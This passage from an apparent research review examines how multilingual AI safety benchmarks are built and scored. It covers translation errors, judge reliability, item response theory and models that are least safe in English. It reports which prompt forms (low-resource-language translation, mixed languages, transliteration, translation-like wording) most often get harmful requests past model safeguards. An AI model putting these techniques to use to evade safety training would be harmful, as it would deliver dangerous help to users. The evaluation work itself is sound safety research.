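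When SEA-LION, Qwen and GPT-4o mini replied to hateful remarks in Tamil, the judge labelled fewer than 0.4% of each model's replies hateful, so it can't have mistaken many harmless replies for hateful ones. It may still have missed subtle hate. The labelled sentences used to measure its accuracy are mostly blunt, whereas the posts were supposed to sound suitable for a general audience. In the English comparison by Jain and colleagues, Perspective API was better at detecting open insults and hate speech, while the safety classifier, Llama Guard, also caught some subtler harmful text. Their scores had a correlation of 0.78.

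Safety classifiers aren't necessarily more accurate in languages with more training data. To build their training set, Krasnodębska and colleagues collected answers that at least one of two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 8B and PolyGuard-Qwen, had labelled unsafe. A researcher then read 100 of these answers per language in English translation and considered 96 of the Polish, 94 of the Spanish and 93 of the English answers dangerous, but only 63 of the French, 63 of the Latvian and 57 of the German. Because one unsafe label was enough to include an answer, these figures overstate the errors in the team's final tests, where GPT-4o mini settled disagreements. Still, false alarms can be common in German and French, which are high-resource languages, and rare in Polish.

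Agreement between judges is a weaker check than agreement with people, because two judges can share the same mistake. It is also easy to misread. When Krasnodębska and colleagues had three models label harmful prompts in each language, more than 90% of the labels matched, but the researchers still noticed clear discrepancies on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

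Suppose two judges agree on 92% of the texts. If each labels half of the texts unsafe, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.84. If each labels 95% unsafe, as can happen with deliberately harmful prompts, chance agreement rises to 90.5% and kappa falls to 0.16. The share of unsafe texts usually differs between languages, so a lower kappa in Latvian than in English would not by itself mean that the judges are worse at Latvian.

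## How prompts are translated and what translation changes

Most multilingual benchmarks use machine-translated prompts, and judges label the model's answers to those translations. If a translation changes the request, two languages can get different unsafe rates even though the model would respond equally safely to the same request in both. Estimates of how often translation changes the request range from under 1% of prompts to about a quarter, depending on the language and on who or what checks the translations. In the one study that repeated its comparisons without the doubtful translations, the large gaps between languages remained. Gaps of a few percentage points are less reliable because changing the translator can create or remove them.

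### How a bad translation affects the unsafe rate

*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear. Whether a distorted prompt raises or lowers the unsafe rate depends on the judge. For example, a request for help with poisoning someone might turn into a question about treating a poisoning, and the model might reply with first-aid advice. A judge that looks for harmful content will call that answer safe, but one that counts every answer except a refusal as a successful attack will call it unsafe.

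| Fault in the translated prompt | Unsafe rate if the judge looks for harmful content | Unsafe rate if the judge counts every non-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful intent is lost or softened | lower | higher |
| The request is now about a different object or person | usually lower | higher if the new request sounds harmless |
| The wording is unnatural | higher if it gets past the safeguards, lower if the model misunderstands it | usually higher |
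| The text is still in English | closer to the English rate | closer to the English rate |
| The translation model's refusal became the prompt | lower | higher |
| The researchers dropped prompts that the translation model refused | probably higher | probably higher |

Text left in English usually makes a language look safer than it is, because most models are safest in English. But Llama-70B gave more harmful answers in English than in Dutch or Amharic, so for a model like this, text left in English would make those languages look less safe than they are.

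Many researchers now use chat models to translate prompts, but developers train these models to decline harmful text, so they may refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* names these refusals as one of the main obstacles to building multilingual safety data. Dropping the refused prompts can create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model behaves identically in English and another language, refusing the 20 most blatant of 100 prompts and answering 8 of the other 80 harmfully. Its unsafe rate in English is 8%. If the translator declines the 20 blatant prompts and the researchers leave them out, the rate in the other language is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

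### Translation, correction and native text in LinguaSafe

In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct such faults before testing any models. Their benchmark has about 45,000 items in 12 languages and mixes three kinds of prompt. Some are translations of English prompts. Others are translations that the team also localised, which the paper calls "transcreated". The rest were originally written in the language, and the team collected them mainly from web forums and social media.

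The procedure for localised prompts has three steps:

1. Google Translate or a language model produces a first version.
2. A language model lists the errors, grades each as critical, major or minor, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the prompt would still work as a safety test. If a faithful translation and a working test conflict, the test takes priority.
3. If the score is too low, a language model rewrites the prompt to fix the listed errors.

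Native or near-native speakers review and correct the model's translations, and a second person reviews at least 10% of them. The translation instructions give the model a fixed sentence to return if it refuses to translate a prompt, which makes refusals easy to find.

The correction steps greatly reduced translation errors. In random samples, plain translations by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. After the full procedure, human inspectors put the rates at 12% and 3%. The errors counted include unconverted dates and currencies as well as mistranslations, so many of the original errors may have had no effect on how a model would answer. But the final error rate is four times as high in Bengali as in Malay, so results in the two languages should be compared with caution.

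Ning and colleagues also told their translators that a prompt could become more harmful than the original but not less, which guards against softened intent. A more severe prompt may be easier for a model to recognise and refuse, but LinguaSafe also penalises failures on severe prompts more heavily, so the net effect on a language's score is hard to predict. The team used two safety classifiers to find harmful native texts, so any harm that the classifiers overlook in Malay, for instance, is missing from the Malay set.

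The main result is a vulnerability score, where higher is worse. It averages the unsafe rate of the model's own answers with a measure from a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick out unsafe prompts. The table lists the languages by their average score across the nine tested models, from lowest to highest.

| Language | Resource level | Average of nine models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
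|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 24.9 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 34.7 |
| Vietnamese | high | 25.8 | 18.7 | 6.1 | 34.1 |
| Malay | low | 27.9 | 19.9 | 26.6 | 33.0 |
| Serbian | medium | 27.9 | 19.2 | 7.9 | 36.2 |
| Arabic | medium | 28.0 | 18.9 | 7.0 | 33.2 |
| Russian | high | 28.3 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 39.5 |
| Thai | medium | 28.8 | 18.6 | 5.9 | 38.7 |
| Czech | high | 28.9 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | high | 29.1 | 27.6 | 23.5 | 36.4 |
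| Korean | medium | 29.5 | 28.2 | 20.1 | 31.0 |
| Hungarian | medium | 31.2 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| Bengali | low | 32.7 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 47.0 |

English has the best average and Bengali the worst, as in the earlier tests. Excluding English, the averages differ little by resource level, at 28.0 for high-resource, 29.1 for medium-resource and 30.3 for low-resource languages. Bengali raises the low-resource average, while Malay, the only other language in that group, scores slightly better than Russian, Czech and Chinese. Ning and colleagues write that most models do significantly better in English than in other languages, but English was the best language for only four of the nine models.

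GPT-4o's four worst languages (Hungarian, Korean, Chinese and Bengali) are all among Claude's five worst. These languages belong to three different resource levels and the models come from different companies, so the prompts themselves may be harder in those four languages. The score for each language combines results from translations and from that language's own native texts. Claude's scores were very low in Thai and Arabic, but it also wrongly treated many harmless prompts in those languages as unsafe.

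### Two audits of machine-translated prompts

Two studies from October 2026 checked their translations in unusual detail. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* translated seven English test sets into 11 languages, including Arabic, Thai, Bengali and Polish. To choose a translator, the researchers tried five language models, each with three sets of instructions, on 70 items in Thai. With the instructions they eventually used, GPT-5.1 returned 70 valid translations, GPT-5-mini 68 and GPT-4o 65. Some of GPT-4o's failures looked like refusals. The researchers picked GPT-5-mini because translating the whole collection would cost about $97, compared with $145 for GPT-5.1.

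An automatic check then tested whether each translation was complete and in the right format. The researchers kept records of the failures for two of the seven sets, where 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed. They had GPT-4o translate these again from the English, and after several rounds only four were missing. Without this step, the two sets would have lost all the failed translations, which were probably not a random sample of the prompts.

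Passing the structural check did not guarantee that a prompt was in the right language. A later check with language-identification software found 274 items, or 1.2% of those audited, still in English. Most were from XSTest, a set of short questions that test both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, where the share was 3.6%. If *u* is the untranslated share, then

measured rate = (1 − *u*) × rate for translated prompts + *u* × rate in English

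The effect is small at these levels. For example, if 3.6% of XSTest's unsafe questions in Turkish had stayed in English, Llama-3.1-8B's Turkish refusal rate would have risen only from 69.5% to about 70.5%. The researchers excluded the untranslated items anyway.

Changes in meaning are harder to count. In one test, the model Gemma-3-12B labelled each prompt harmful or benign without seeing its versions in other languages. Of the prompts it judged harmful in English, it judged 6.7% benign in translation. The rate ranged from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian. But Gemma also disagreed with the original labels on 11.3% of the English prompts, so its own errors must account for some of these changes. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower on translated prompts than on English ones, which gives a rough idea of how much translation contributed to the changes.

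In a second test, Gemma compared each translation with its English source and rated 99.6% of them as preserving the intent or the mathematical content. It rated only 0.3% of the safety prompts and conversations as softened. Gemma found a problem with well under 1% of the translations in this comparison, but when it labeled the source and translation separately, its labels differed for more than twenty times as large a share of harmful prompts. The researchers describe such judges as lenient and treat the 99.6% as a screening result rather than a measure of quality.

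The finished translations shifted results in different directions. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 17 percentage points lower in Bengali than in English for plain unsafe questions, but 28 points higher for harmful requests wrapped in long role-play scenarios. The researchers suspect that the model follows long scenarios less well in Bengali. They also note that text in other scripts takes up more tokens, so their length limit cut off more of the non-English answers, which can make harmful answers look less harmful.

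The other study, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, repeated its comparisons using only the translations that had passed. In its main experiment, ten models receive harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page. The study records whether the model opens the page and, if so, whether its answer is harmful. The models opened the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in six other languages.

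GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o judged whether the Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili versions of the 296 HarmBench requests preserved the action, the target and the details. They accepted at least 98% of the Chinese and Hindi versions. In Igbo, GPT-4.1 accepted 93.9%, GPT-4o accepted 86.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 74.0% in the stricter check mentioned earlier. The apparent error rate of the same Igbo translations therefore ranges from 6% to 26%, depending on the check. All three judges accepted 202 of the 296 Igbo requests and 263 of the Swahili ones. The next table shows how far the ten-model averages in these languages exceed those in English, in percentage points.

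| Comparison with English | All 296 requests | Requests that all three judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo, pages opened | +27.5 | +23.3 |
| Swahili, pages opened | +18.9 | +18.9 |
| Igbo, harmful answers after opening | +7.1 | +9.3 |
| Swahili, harmful answers after opening | +6.1 | +6.2 |

Faulty translations could therefore explain about four of the 27.5 points in Igbo and none of the gap in Swahili. The two Igbo results move in opposite directions, as they would if translation had softened the requests. A model is more willing to open a page for a milder-sounding request, but its answer is then less likely to be harmful. However, the change in harmfulness is small, and dropping a third of the requests may also have changed the mix of topics.

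The researchers also had a different GPT model produce a second set of Hindi and Igbo translations, and gave these to the four commercial models. In Igbo, the increase in opened pages over English was 34.2 points with the first translations and 29.7 with the second. In Hindi, it fell from 4.3 points to 1.0. Among the Hindi requests for which Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page, it gave harmful answers to 63.0% with the first translations and 49.1% with the second. Both percentages are based on few answers, but a difference of 14 points between two translations into the same language is larger than many of the reported differences between languages.

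### Mixed languages, other scripts and translation-like wording

*Minionese*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, deliberately varies the form of the prompt, using ordinary translation, mixed languages, transliteration and repeated machine translation. It uses 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench, each paired with a harmless counterpart. The languages are grouped into four resource tiers, from English and Spanish in the highest to Yoruba and Guarani in the lowest. The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

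With ordinary translation, the harmful prompts succeeded much more often in lower-resource languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate averaged about 8% in the top resource tier and nearly 80% in the bottom one, including 100% in Yoruba. The bottom-tier average was about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B.

These are some of the highest rates since 2023, but they measure something different from most unsafe rates, because *Minionese* counts every answer that its judge doesn't classify as a refusal. The researchers excluded incoherent answers, but their filter checks only language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would count as a success. Gaikwad's classifier, which detects harmful content, found it in only about 9% of the same Llama model's answers in Yoruba. His prompts were different, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between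 9% and 100%.

The same scoring rule makes the results for translation-like wording hard to interpret. For Aya in Korean, the success rate rose from 14% with ordinary translation to 51% with this wording. For Llama in Hindi, it rose from 15% to 48%. The researchers suggest that the new phrasing weakens the models' detection of harm. But each further round of translation can also make the request less harmful, and a model that answers a milder request is not necessarily less safe. Checking the prompts' meaning, as in the tool-use study, would help to separate these explanations.

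Mixed-language prompts gave the most even results across the four tiers. In Yoruba, 82% succeeded against Llama and 62% against Aya. The Llama rate is lower than with ordinary translation, but the Aya rate is well above the 35% average for ordinary translation in the bottom tier, so the effect of mixing languages differs between models. These results also suggest that a prompt with some words accidentally left in English may produce different results from both the English version and a full translation.

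Transliteration produced very high success rates for several well-resourced languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, such as Chinese and Korean, but rates near zero for some languages that do. Qwen's success rate in Yoruba fell from 75% with ordinary translation to 0% with transliteration, which is puzzling because Yoruba already uses Latin letters and the conversion should have changed little. A fault in the converted prompts or the scoring seems at least as likely as an improvement in the safeguards.

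The summary of all four forms also conflicts with the detailed results. It puts Aya at 95% "comply" in the bottom tier, or 19 of the 20 combinations of language and form, but the detailed results give Aya a rate of 0% for at least two of them. The rise with ordinary translation appears in all three models and is better supported than the claim of a sharp break between the second and third tiers.

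The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell harmful prompts from their harmless versions. The classifiers worked well in the first three tiers, even in languages where the models often complied, but were close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. This may be because the models no longer represent the harm in those languages. Machine translation may also have blurred the difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, since people checked the harmless versions only in English, before translation.

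### Literal and localised versions of the same prompt

A literal translation can preserve a prompt's meaning and still sound foreign, so a localised version might get a different response. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compares the two in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers used Google Translate to translate prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English set, and native speakers on the team corrected the results. They then rewrote the corrected prompts to fit local life while keeping the harmful intent, and checked one another's work.

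The study measures what happens inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters instead of counting unsafe answers, because the researchers consider automatic judges unreliable in these languages. As Aziz and colleagues did, they subtracted the average activations for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. This gives a direction *r* in English and a direction *s* in each African language. The part of the English pattern that is also present in the other language is

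retained share = (*r* · *s*) ÷ (*r* · *r*)

A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language shift the activations along the English direction as far as harmful English prompts do, and 0% would mean that they cause no shift in that direction.

The retained share was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language. The clear exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. Localising the prompts also made little difference elsewhere. For example, the share in Twi fell from 3.7% to 2.4% in Mistral, and the share in Amharic rose from −1.2% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5.

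The researchers also calculated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase, either in English or in the language of the prompt. The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. The difference comes entirely from Hausa, where the probability rose from 3.57% to 3.95%. The other three languages averaged 0.21% in both versions.

A 1% chance of a standard refusal does not imply a 99% unsafe rate, because a model can also refuse in other words or in the wrong language, or fail to give a coherent answer. Native speakers who read the outputs found a lot of repetition, copied prompts and broken text. They also found some fluent harmful answers, including one from Mistral in Swahili. Since these problems affect both versions, the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone. That comparison gives no sign that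 literal translation by itself hides or creates a large safety failure in these four languages.

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports unsafe rates for both translated and localised HarmBench prompts. The average unsafe rate was lower on localised prompts for seven of the eight models. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 5.3% on translated prompts and 2.6% on localised ones. The exception was Apertus 8B, with 10.1% on translated prompts and 12.2% on localised ones. The two groups of prompts are not fully matched, because the researchers localised a prompt only where a local name or organisation fitted.

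### What each way of checking can miss

Back-translation, the oldest of the common checks, uses a second system to translate the prompt back into English so that researchers can compare the result with the original. It can reveal omissions and changed objects even when none of the researchers read the language. But the second system's errors can make a good translation look bad. The check can also miss a bad translation, because an idiom translated word for word may come back perfectly even if no native speaker would understand the translated version.

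Similarity scores are a faster way to check translations. A model converts the original and the translation into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match, with 1 as a perfect match. This catches translations that are about something else entirely, but a missing "not" or a changed target may barely affect the score. Different scores also agreed poorly with one another in the reasoning-guided translation study. Of its seven test sets, JBB-Behaviors, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, had the lowest average similarity (0.84) but the best match after back-translation.

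Translation quality scores also can't be used to rank languages. A related tool that estimates translation quality gave Bengali the highest average and Arabic the lowest, but the researchers drew no conclusion from this because the tool's scale differs between languages. Zhang and colleagues found that such scores explain very little of how safely models respond.

Native speakers can judge tone and plausibility, which the automatic checks largely ignore. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers read some of the most problematic prompts, and several seemed less threatening or less specific in the other language even though the translation was perfect. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed prompts that automatic judges had already approved. The experts rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but with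 only 65% of the "benign" ones. Harmful prompts mislabeled as benign would make a model look too cautious, because refusing them would count against it.

Native review has weaknesses too. The experts provided 15 sets of ratings for 11 languages, so most languages had only one reviewer, with nobody to check their judgement. Reviewers also miss errors, such as the mistranslations in MultiJail. Many languages have no reviewers, and the tool-use study's researchers could not find suitable native speakers to review their translated requests.

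The samples are often too small to give much reassurance. The reasoning-guided translation study plans a bilingual review of 15 items per language, ten of them about safety and five about mathematics. If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen items, the true error rate could still, at the usual 95% level, be as high as

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten items the limit is 26%, the same as the share of Igbo requests that failed Gemini's check. Lowering it to 3% would take about 100 items per language with no errors.

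## A statistical test of the individual prompts

Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on 61 model configurations and fitted a statistical model to the results to find prompts that get unexpectedly unsafe answers in one particular language. The alternative, having native speakers read every translation, is slow, and they can't tell from the wording alone how much an awkward phrase will change a model's answers.

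Safety did not simply decline from high-resource to low-resource languages, and more than a third of the configurations were least safe in English. The prompt mattered far more than the language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the unexpected differences, although some of the largest differences involved serious mistranslations.

A configuration is one of 16 models from five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek), run at one of up to four settings for how randomly it chooses words. Each configuration answered each of MultiJail's 3,150 items ten times, which gave about 1.9 million answers across all configurations. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 1 (step-by-step harmful help) to 5 (a clear refusal), or 0 if it was invalid. The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe, and left out invalid and missing answers, which made up 0.7% of the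 data.

### A method from school exams

An unsafe rate has the same weakness as a percentage mark in an exam. A pupil with 60% may be weak or may have sat a hard exam. Testing organisations separate the two with item response theory, which places each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty on a common scale. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

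The function σ turns any number into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. The abilities and difficulties come from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so a question that even strong pupils miss gets a high difficulty.

Translated exams have a further complication. A maths question that relies on the rules of baseball may be harder in Swahili than in English, even for pupils who are equally good at maths. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, and Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in safety tests. In their version the models take the place of the pupils, and a safe answer counts as correct:

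P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

| Symbol | What it belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | a model | how safely the model answers in general |
| *δ* | a model in one language | how much better or worse this model does in this language |
| *β* | a prompt | how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| *γ* | a language | how much harder the language makes all prompts |
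| *τ* | a prompt in one language | the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| *α* | a prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the baseline, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero for English. The last kind of difficulty, *τ*, is the cross-lingual item gap, which is negative when a prompt is easier to answer safely than the rest of the formula predicts.

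In a hypothetical example, a model has *θ* = 1, a prompt has *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, and *δ* is 0 in every language. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(1), or 73%. In a language with *γ* = 0.2, it falls to σ(0.8), or 69%. If this prompt also has *τ* = 0.8 in that language, the chance is σ(0), or 50%. A comparison of raw rates would show only the fall from 73% to 50%. The formula attributes 4 points to the language as a whole and 19 points to this prompt in this language.

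With a higher *α*, the same differences affect the chances more. The average *α* in MultiJail was about 2.7, which would make the three chances 94%, 90% and 50%.

### Anchor prompts and small gaps

The answers alone can't determine all these numbers. Adding 0.5 to *γ* for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from *τ* for every Swahili prompt leaves every predicted probability the same. So does raising *δ* and *γ* for Swahili by an equal amount. A positive *δ* therefore shows that a model does well in Swahili compared with other models, but not that it is safer in Swahili than in English.

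Exam designers deal with this problem by finding anchors, which are questions that work equally well in both languages, and measuring the other questions against them. Zhang and colleagues found no anchors using a standard procedure, which requires prompts to behave the same way in all ten languages, so they used a looser method. They first dropped prompts that nearly always or almost never got a safe answer. For the rest, they calculated how much each prompt's difficulty and sharpness differed between English and each other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the smallest average difference.

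They then built two assumptions into the estimates. The first is that the anchors' gaps must be very close to zero. The second, a "horseshoe" prior on the other prompts, is that most gaps are tiny and a few may be large. This prior shrinks small values of *τ* towards zero and leaves large ones mostly unchanged. The result that most prompts have little or no gap therefore comes partly from the method's assumptions.

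The 40 anchors are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the correct gaps. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated answers with known gaps and counted how many of the chosen anchors were wrong. Of the last two columns, one shows the results when the gaps went in both directions, in the same proportions as in their real estimates, and the other shows the results when every gap made a prompt harder.

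| Prompts with a real gap | Wrong anchors if chosen at random | Wrong anchors, gaps in both directions | Wrong anchors, all gaps harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 25% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 17% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 60% |

The method works well when few prompts have gaps. If translation makes half of the prompts harder and none easier, it does worse than a random choice, because it would treat the harder prompts as normal and the unaffected ones as unusually easy. The simulation with gaps in both directions is more reassuring but partly circular, because its gaps come from estimates that already depend on the chosen anchors.

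Evidence from other kinds of tests suggests that gaps may be common. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the same theory to about 100 open models, using maths problems in 11 languages and knowledge questions in seven. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, they found that 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. Swahili had the highest share for knowledge questions (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest in maths (63%). Harmful requests may behave differently, but these shares are in the range where the choice of anchors starts to become unreliable.

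Dhar and colleagues also found that *α* is the least stable part of the model. On a scale where 1 means every language ranks the items identically, difficulty scored 0.54 for the maths problems and *α* only about 0.19. Zhang and colleagues use one *α* per prompt for all ten languages, but one of their checks suggests this is too simple. *α* showed signs of changing in an average of 5.6 of the nine other languages for ordinary prompts and 3.0 for the anchors. With hundreds of answers per item, such tests also detect differences too small to matter. But where *α* does change, the gap for strong models differs from the gap for weak ones, and a single *τ* depends partly on which models the researchers tested.

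### Models that were least safe in English

The raw unsafe rates differ much more between companies than between the settings of one model. The last column gives the number of configurations whose unsafe rate is higher in English than in any of the other nine languages.

| Family | Configurations | Unsafe rate across all languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
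| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

English came last for safety in 22 of 61 cases. If all ten languages were equally safe, it would come last by chance in about six. The GPT models fit the older pattern better and often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok shows the largest reversal. Across its 16 configurations, 22.0% of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of this comes from the eight configurations that answer without a separate reasoning step, where the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For the eight reasoning configurations it was 10.0% and 6.8%. (The paper's main text gives an English rate of about 35% for Grok as a whole, but its appendix shows that this figure belongs to the non-reasoning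 versions.)

Over all 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages. Much of this is due to Grok. It accounts for about a quarter of the configurations, so its gap between English and Bengali is enough to put English 2.5 points above Bengali in the overall average. This average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses a GPT model.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of XSafety, with about 300 prompts in each language and one answer per prompt. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight of the 22 are GPT configurations, though no GPT configuration was least safe in English on MultiJail. Some of the 22 results may be due to chance. For a model that answers 5% of 300 prompts unsafely, the margin of error is about 2.4 points either way, which could easily change which of ten languages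 is least safe.

### Possible causes of the reversal

The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so they are not independent tests. Changing a model's randomness setting changed its estimated safety (*θ*) by only 0.04 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.47 between different models with similar unsafe rates. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, six of the 16 (37.5%) were least safe in English, almost the same share as among all 61 configurations (36.1%). The reversal therefore isn't a result of counting some models more often than others. But four of the six are Grok models, and models from one company probably share much of their safety training. The evidence is more safely described as a clear pattern at xAI and DeepSeek and a mixed one at Anthropic.

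A model might also seem safe in Javanese only because it doesn't understand the question. To test this for Grok, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the language. It found them in 4.0% of the Javanese answers, 1.8% of the Swahili ones and 0.7% of the Bengali ones. Without these answers and those that the company's service had blocked, the unsafe rates are 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali, so English is still six to ten points higher. Failure to understand could account for the remaining gap between English and Javanese only if the check had missed more than six times as many cases as it found.

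The check counts any answer that engages with the content as genuine, so a model that misreads a request and answers a harmless version of it would still pass. However, when the researchers read 300 answers from configurations that were least safe in English, they found detailed compliance in well-resourced languages and short refusals in low-resource ones. A model that misunderstands requests does not usually behave this way.

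A biased judge is also an unlikely cause. If GPT-5.2, the judge, missed harmful content in Bengali or Swahili, every model would look safer in those languages, but its ratings showed GPT models to be less safe in Swahili.

The original language of the prompts may matter more. As with Llama-70B, translation may have weakened phrasing that gets past safeguards in English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that every model received the same translations and only some model families show the reversal. Still, a particular English phrasing could get past Grok's safeguards but not GPT's.

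Wang and colleagues took 13 of XSafety's 14 issues from a Chinese benchmark, although the researchers describe XSafety as mainly English-authored. It is therefore a better test than they seem to realise of whether models are simply most vulnerable in the prompts' original language. If so, models should do worst in Chinese, but English was still the least safe language for 22 configurations.

Familiarity with the English prompts could explain part of the difference between families. Wang and colleagues kept the public prompt collections of OpenAI and Anthropic out of XSafety because developers had probably already trained models on them. Deng and colleagues drew MultiJail from those two collections. A model trained to refuse these prompts in English will look safest in English, even if its safeguards are no better there in general. This would fit the GPT results, where the reversal is absent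 on MultiJail and appears in eight configurations on XSafety, but nobody has tested it directly.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another cause, that newer models' safeguards react more readily to text in low-resource languages. If so, Grok might also refuse more harmless requests in Bengali, and its lower unsafe rate would partly reflect general caution. MultiJail has no matched set of harmless prompts, so it can't show whether this is the case. The researchers also used only commercial models whose internals they couldn't inspect, so they couldn't trace the reversal to training data, human feedback or the way the models split up text.

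### How large the gaps are and where they occur

The gaps are reasonably stable. When the researchers split the data in half and estimated *τ* on each half, the two sets of values correlated at 0.90. When they restarted the estimation from different random values, 90 of the 100 largest gaps stayed the same.

The size of *τ* is only modestly related to a language's resource level. Its average absolute value is 0.58 for MultiJail's three high-resource languages, 0.66 for the medium-resource ones and 0.71 for the low-resource ones. Javanese has the largest average (0.89), followed by Korean (0.78), but low-resource Swahili (0.60) is below high-resource Vietnamese (0.65). Language and type of harm together explain just 8.2% of the variation in *τ*, and the rest is specific to particular prompts in particular languages.

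Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps are more concentrated in concrete, physical harms such as theft and weapons than in abstract ones such as discrimination. Theft has the highest average among the 100 largest gaps, at 4.02, but this depends heavily on one prompt about stealing a car, which has a very large *τ* in eight languages. The other theft items average about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination. The averages for weapons (2.70) and fraud (2.78) don't depend on that prompt, but fraud is hardly a physical harm. The evidence for a divide between physical and abstract harms is therefore weak.

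### What translation quality explains

To see whether bad translations cause the gaps, the researchers compared *τ* with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was about −0.10, which means that translation quality as measured explains only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Native speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai also rated all 945 translated prompts in their languages from 1 to 5, and their ratings had almost no correlation with *τ* (−0.01).

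Even so, the 40 prompts that they rated 1 or 2 had an average *τ* of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those rated 4 or 5. Six of these poor translations, four in Bengali and two in Chinese, were also among the items with the most extreme gaps. In one Bengali prompt, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up. In another, illegal drugs became medicine. In both languages, a prompt about drugging someone's drink became a question about drinking it.

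A weak overall correlation and a few badly distorted items are compatible, because bad translations are rare. If a share *p* of the items is badly translated and their average *τ* is *d* higher than that of the others, then

share of variation explained = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² ÷ *s*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of *τ* over all items. Suppose that 4% of the items are badly translated, that their average is 0.5 higher, and that *s* is 1. Bad translation then explains 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.25, or about 1% of the variation. Within that 4%, one item may have a *τ* of 8. With *α* = 1, a gap of this size is enough to take a prompt from a 99.97% chance of a safe answer to 50%.

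The 1% estimate may also be too low. The automatic measures agreed poorly with the native speakers, with average correlations of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, and a poor measure of quality will show a weak link with *τ* even if quality matters a great deal. The native speakers' ratings are limited because they vary little, with nearly nine in ten items getting a 4 or 5.

The prompt about stealing a car also shows that a large gap doesn't prove a translation is bad. Its *τ* was 7.92 in Thai, nearly as high as the 8.20 in Bengali, yet the Thai version is not among the six poor translations. The English prompt contains a slang term closely tied to car theft, which may make models unusually likely to refuse it. If so, any translation without an equally obvious term would have a large *τ*.

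The scoring scale has no score that clearly fits a harmless answer to a mistranslated, innocent prompt. Its top two scores are for refusals and the lower ones are for answers that leak or provide harmful help, so a harmless answer may count as unsafe. About 57% of the answers to the Bengali question about warming up a car counted as unsafe.

### Faults in MultiJail

The ratings also provide a check on MultiJail, for which Deng and colleagues had set a target pass rate above 97%. Of the 945 translations that Zhang and colleagues had rated, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems, for a total of 106 (11%).

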